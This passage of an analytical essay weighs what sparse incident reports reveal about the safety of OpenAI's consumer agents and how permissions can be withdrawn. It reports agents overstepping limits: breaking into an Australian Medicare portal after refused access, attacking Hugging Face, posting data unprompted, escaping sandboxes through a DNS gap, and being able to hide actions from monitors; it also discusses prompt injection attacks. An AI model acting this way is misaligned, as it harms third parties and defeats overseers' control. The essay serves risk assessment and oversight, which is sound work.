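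The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. For unwanted purchases, *d* is probably close to 100 percent because people check their card statements, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that agents rarely buy things by mistake. For stolen data, *d* could be below 1 percent. OpenAI could estimate *d* by planting harmless instructions on pages that volunteers' agents visit and counting how many of the resulting mistakes its monitors or the volunteers notice. If they noticed 950 out of 1,000, the limit in the example would fall from 300 harmful sessions to about three.

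### Why the next million sessions may be different

The calculation also treats sessions as independent, but one criminal group could poison a popular website and hit thousands of agents in a day. For such attacks, it makes more sense to count months than sessions. Even if people noticed every such campaign, twelve months without one would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about a 22 percent chance of one starting in any given month (1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

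A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that an agent resists planted instructions. Suppose that one session in 100,000 encounters such an instruction and that a third of those attacks succeed. A million sessions would contain about ten attacks and three successful thefts. If people notice 1 percent of thefts, there would probably be no reports. Attackers also respond to adoption, so the attack rate can change as more people use the agent.

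Now suppose the agent becomes popular enough that criminals target it, and one session in 1,000 encounters an attack. The same agent would then have about 330 harmful sessions per million. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers, so Atlas's quiet record came from a period when few criminals were trying.

A safe year with watch mode is also weak evidence for letting ChatGPT Work run overnight, because users were supervising the agent. Watch mode required Operator users to stay at the screen on sensitive sites, and they approved most consequential actions. If they stopped nine out of ten harmful actions, removing the supervision would increase the harm tenfold even if the model stayed the same. The harm would also be harder to detect, because the person most likely to notice a mistake would no longer be watching.

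### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't record the incident until August. Nobody has shown that prompt injection caused the break-in. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent used an experimental, internal-only model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's agents harm their users, but it shows how long a failure can go unnoticed.

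OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. It had asked the model to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the server for the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance program, carry out its instructions without a password. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

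Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament:

- **June 19:** The agent gets into the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **August 12:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
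- **September 11:** Staff at the agency see the email during a daily check.
- **September 15:** The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.

OpenAI found the breach only because its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July, which led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia, the victim, learned of the breach only when its staff saw OpenAI's email, 84 days after the agent got in. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

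The first description of the damage was also incomplete. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But the later statement that IT-Online reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has consistently said it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and that by then the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

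A delay of 54 days is long compared with some of OpenAI's rollouts. It offered ChatGPT agent to Enterprise and Edu customers 22 days after launching it, and the preview of ChatGPT Work for those customers lasted two weeks. If failures in these products took as long to surface as the Medicare breach did, OpenAI would have learned almost nothing from seeing no failures over such short periods. But two incidents can't establish a typical delay, and OpenAI may watch its customers' agents more closely than it watched its own experiments.

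OpenAI also had an advantage in the Medicare case, because it could search the records of its own runs afterwards. With a consumer product, some of the evidence may be gone. ChatGPT agent's screenshots, for example, lasted only until the user deleted the conversation.

### The case for learning from release

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the agents were safe. The best reason for releasing them anyway is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. In the Operator card, OpenAI warned that even a perfect evaluation score would not guarantee the same performance in real use, and it expected people to find uses that produced "different patterns of errors".

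OpenAI tightened its requirements for transactions after its agent bought unwanted eggs for Fowler, and it gave the Atlas agent a separate clipboard five days after Fortune reported a clipboard attack. Outsiders found these problems for free, and later users benefited from the fixes.

The known damage from the consumer agents has also been small. Fowler lost $31.43, and researchers found most of the security flaws before any known criminal use. Even the Medicare breach, by a model with fewer safeguards, did not expose individual medical claims or payment details, according to Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles.

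Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from an agent. If a million sessions saved ten minutes each, they would save about 167,000 hours in total. If 300 of those sessions did harm, each would have to take more than 550 hours from its victim to cancel out the benefit. By this estimate, an agent could be worth releasing even if people noticed only 1 percent of the harm it did.

I assumed the ten-minute saving, and Operator often saved its early users no time. The total also combines gains and losses that may fall on different people, since the user saves the time but the victim may be a colleague or patient whose messages were in the user's inbox. Adults can reasonably accept a risk to their own accounts, as many did when they turned on agent mode, but they can't accept it for the people who write to them.

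This defense is strongest for Operator. OpenAI released it to a small group, required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites, and gave it a browser without their logins. A failure would affect few people, and someone would probably see it. The defense is weaker for Atlas, which OpenAI launched worldwide with an agent that could use its subscribers' existing logins. Operator's record could provide plenty of evidence about checkout mistakes, but much less about what an attacker could do in a browser where users were already signed in to their accounts.

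OpenAI's research also weakens the claim that a company has to release an agent to discover its failures. The company's automated attacker found ways to attack Atlas that had not appeared in outside reports. OpenAI could have done more of this testing before launch, although the attacker's methods may not have been ready.

Near misses would be more informative than the absence of known victims. Every time a user rejects a confirmation request, or a monitor correctly stops an attack, OpenAI learns about a harm that could have happened without the safeguard. If users rejected one payment request in 200 because the order was wrong, OpenAI could estimate how many wrong orders would go through without that confirmation before removing it. It could publish such counts for each product without revealing how any attack worked.

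## Whether permissions can be withdrawn once others depend on them

Releasing agents in stages limits the damage from a mistake only if OpenAI can withdraw permissions it has already granted. Suppose a new permission harms ten users a day. If OpenAI took 54 days to notice, as long as it took to document the Medicare breach, about 540 people would be harmed before it could react. If it then gave 30 days' notice, as it did when it closed Atlas, another 300 would be harmed. OpenAI could cut off a dangerous permission much faster, because connected apps and the cloud browser run through its servers, but it might hesitate if thousands of businesses relied on the permission.

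### Four kinds of reversal

OpenAI can reverse an expansion in four ways:

- It can close a product, as it did with Atlas.
- It can remove a capability from a product that stays open, for example by making every email connector read-only again.
- It can restore supervision, so that the agent can do the same things but needs a person to approve them or watch.
- It can try to undo harm that an agent has already done to someone.

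Withdrawing a product may change little if the same permission exists elsewhere. After OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent, for example, someone who had connected a Gmail account could still use that account in ordinary chats.

Discontinuing a product can also create new risks. OpenAI urged people to leave Atlas because a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates. Its advice on logins was confusing, because the same help page promises options for exporting cookies "where available" but says users can't import cookies into another browser. Anyone who exported them would have a file that might still give access to their accounts after Atlas had stopped working.

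Restoring supervision is technically easy and may only require changing a default, but it removes much of what makes an unattended agent useful, especially for overnight tasks.

Whether anyone can undo the harm an agent causes depends on what it did. A shop can refund a dozen eggs, but once a thief has read a stolen email, the disclosure can't be reversed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. Had the information been private, OpenAI could have deleted the posts but not the copies other people had made.

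Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A warning lets a victim change passwords and look for further damage, but it is less useful when it arrives late. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized to Australia in late September for access to four government websites, three months after the June breach.

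### What merchants and developers had to build

To sell through Instant Checkout, a merchant had to supply a product feed, run a server that could open and update checkout sessions, and accept payment tokens. When OpenAI removed the feature, the feeds kept some value because ChatGPT still used them for product search, but the checkout work lost most of its purpose in ChatGPT.

OpenAI could make this change without disrupting many businesses, since at most about 30 Shopify merchants had joined. Some retailers probably welcomed it, because they wanted customers on their own sites. The decision would have been much harder if the million merchants OpenAI announced had joined and come to rely on the sales. Instant Checkout is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can withdraw an unpopular feature, but only weak evidence that it could do the same with a popular one.

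The Agentic Commerce Protocol is harder to withdraw because OpenAI and Stripe made it an open standard, and Adyen already has its own instructions for merchants on using it. OpenAI can stop sending orders through the protocol, but it can't stop other companies' agents from doing so. The limits on payment tokens would still apply to those agents because the specification includes them, but ChatGPT's confirmation screen would not. Another agent could therefore use the same tokens with a weaker check on what the buyer wanted.

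If someone found a serious flaw in the commerce protocol, OpenAI could publish a correction, but every company using the protocol would have to install it. A flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, remained exploitable even after its developers had corrected the source code. OpenAI found the vulnerability during its security tests in the autumn of 2026. According to Reuters, Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Attackers could still exploit it in systems running popular web software such as Node.js.

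Developers who build MCP servers depend less on OpenAI because they can offer the same server to several companies' agents. PPC Land reports that Meta opened its advertising system to Claude and ChatGPT through an MCP server in April 2026. The agents can read campaign reports, create ads and manage product catalogs. If OpenAI withdrew write access from ChatGPT, Meta would still have a working server, and advertisers could switch to Claude.

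That protects developers, but it makes a withdrawal by OpenAI alone less effective. An advertiser who switched to Claude would be safer only if Claude resisted attacks better or Anthropic supervised it more closely. OpenAI would also lose a customer, which gives it a reason to keep a permission that its competitors still offer. The visual parts of an app, such as a map or a slide editor made for ChatGPT conversations, are probably harder to reuse, so their developers would have more reason to object to a withdrawal.

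OpenAI may have withdrawn write access from some developers once. Pro users seem to have lost it for custom connectors by December 2025 and regained it by June 2026. If this was a real withdrawal and not a documentation error, it lasted several months at most.

### Workflows and habits

Organizations come to depend on an agent when they arrange regular work around it. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Work includes an example from Zapier, which makes automation software. Zapier's head of enterprise marketing, Angela Ferrante, used Work to build a system that reviews thousands of sales leads a month, according to PPC Land. It tracks each potential customer through the company's sales database, email and other tools, finds where staff failed to follow up, and produces a weekly dashboard. Ferrante credited it with revealing seven figures in potential sales. Those sales may never be made, and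 OpenAI chose the example to promote the product, but a company that believed the figure would protest if the system stopped.

How much Zapier would lose depends on what OpenAI took away. Closing Work would end the reviews. Removing write access to email and the sales database might hardly affect them, because the system mostly needs read access. Requiring a person to approve each important action would add some work, though probably much less than reviewing the leads by hand. If OpenAI knew which parts of a permission its customers used, it could therefore often remove the most dangerous part without destroying the workflow.

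When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser, it asked administrators to find out which members used it, check whether the replacements were available in their workspace, and update their onboarding and support documents. Individual users had to save their bookmarks, open tabs and history, because these might not transfer automatically.

Atlas was still in use in May 2026, when it accounted for 20.3 percent of the web agent traffic measured by the company HUMAN Security, compared with roughly 47 percent for Comet, according to figures cited by PPC Land. These shares don't measure how many people used either browser. But OpenAI was willing to close a product with about a fifth of that traffic, which is evidence against a strong form of lock-in.

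After losing ChatGPT agent, subscribers in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* asked OpenAI to restore agent mode or give Work the same ability to use logged-in pages. One wanted a migration guide and a clear date for the change. By November, OpenAI had added sign-in and takeover to Work's cloud browser. The complaints may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI could have already planned it. Forum threads attract people with problems, so this one can't show how many subscribers minded the loss.

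### What OpenAI withdrew, and what came back

OpenAI replaced or closed Operator, Atlas and ChatGPT agent within about nineteen months of Operator's launch, and it also removed Instant Checkout. In each case, most of the capability remained available or later returned.

| What OpenAI withdrew | What happened to the capability | What changed in the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's separate site | It moved into ChatGPT agent, which had more tools | OpenAI kept the four main limits |
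| Instant Checkout, March 2026 | Agents could pay again through ChatGPT Wallet, eight months later | The user approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint |
| Atlas, August 2026 | The Chrome extension can use existing logins | The agent asks before each new site by default, but watch mode is not documented |
| ChatGPT agent, 2026 | Work lacked browser logins at first and had them by November | A secure form keeps passwords from the agent's model |

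The table suggests that OpenAI closes products but keeps widening what their successors can do. It gives little support to the idea that OpenAI can't close a product once people use it. Dependence could explain this pattern, because users and businesses ask for the capability back after a product closes. OpenAI could also have wanted more capable agents from the start. Both explanations predict the same sequence, so the table can't show which is right.

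Restoring a capability can be consistent with caution. ChatGPT Wallet has a stronger check on payments than Operator had, so keeping users on the older method would not have improved safety. Restoring logins is harder to defend, because the new form protects the password but not the signed-in account.

A few tighter limits did last. After a clipboard attack in October 2025, OpenAI gave the Atlas agent its own clipboard, and the company's release notes record no reversal. After Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, OpenAI introduced stricter requirements for transactions. In OpenAI's tests, later models asked for confirmation before 98 to 100 percent of financial transactions, so that change seems to have held too. Neither limit inconvenienced users much, because a separate clipboard barely affects what the agent can do and few people object to approving a payment.

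There is much less evidence that OpenAI will permanently withdraw something its customers want. The clearest test was the cloud browser's ban on logins, which applied to all the browser's users and prevented useful tasks. OpenAI lifted the ban within about four months.

OpenAI can avoid having to withdraw permissions by holding a model back before anyone depends on it. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model sometimes acted without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July after reporting that that model also occasionally went beyond what users intended. The fault may have been worse in Astra, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

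### The September 2026 pause

OpenAI also stopped some of its own models from using tools that month. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused the rest of the training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model, so that wording, taken literally, could have included the agents that customers use.

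OpenAI probably didn't switch off its customers' agents during the pause. When the pause ended, OpenAI said it was resuming training and "internal inference", according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI introduced two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week it announced the pause. On September 29, OpenAI added its personal agents, dots, to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It is unlikely to have been preparing new agents while its customers' existing ones were switched off.

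The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI counts it as 11 days, apparently starting from the incident on September 20. But Condon places the decision to halt training on September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

OpenAI had set two conditions for ending it: confirming that it had closed the gap, and attacking the system further to look for others. It assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. ANI quotes OpenAI as saying it patched software and tightened its network restrictions in response. OpenAI found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out a harder one.

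In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, Reuters reports.

OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, so that part of the reversal was meant to last. The company also expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

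OpenAI's research pause after the Hugging Face attack in July is good evidence that it can stop its own work quickly, but weaker evidence that it would do the same to paying customers. The company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. Meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Customers were largely unaffected because work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

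OpenAI could use the same method for a customer permission. If attackers began exploiting write access, it could make all connected apps read-only, then restore write access one app at a time after testing each. A company whose agent only reads sales data would notice little, but one whose agent sends hundreds of emails a day would need staff to take over that work. OpenAI could make that handover easier by telling businesses, before they build on a permission, what rate of successful attacks would lead it to switch the permission off.
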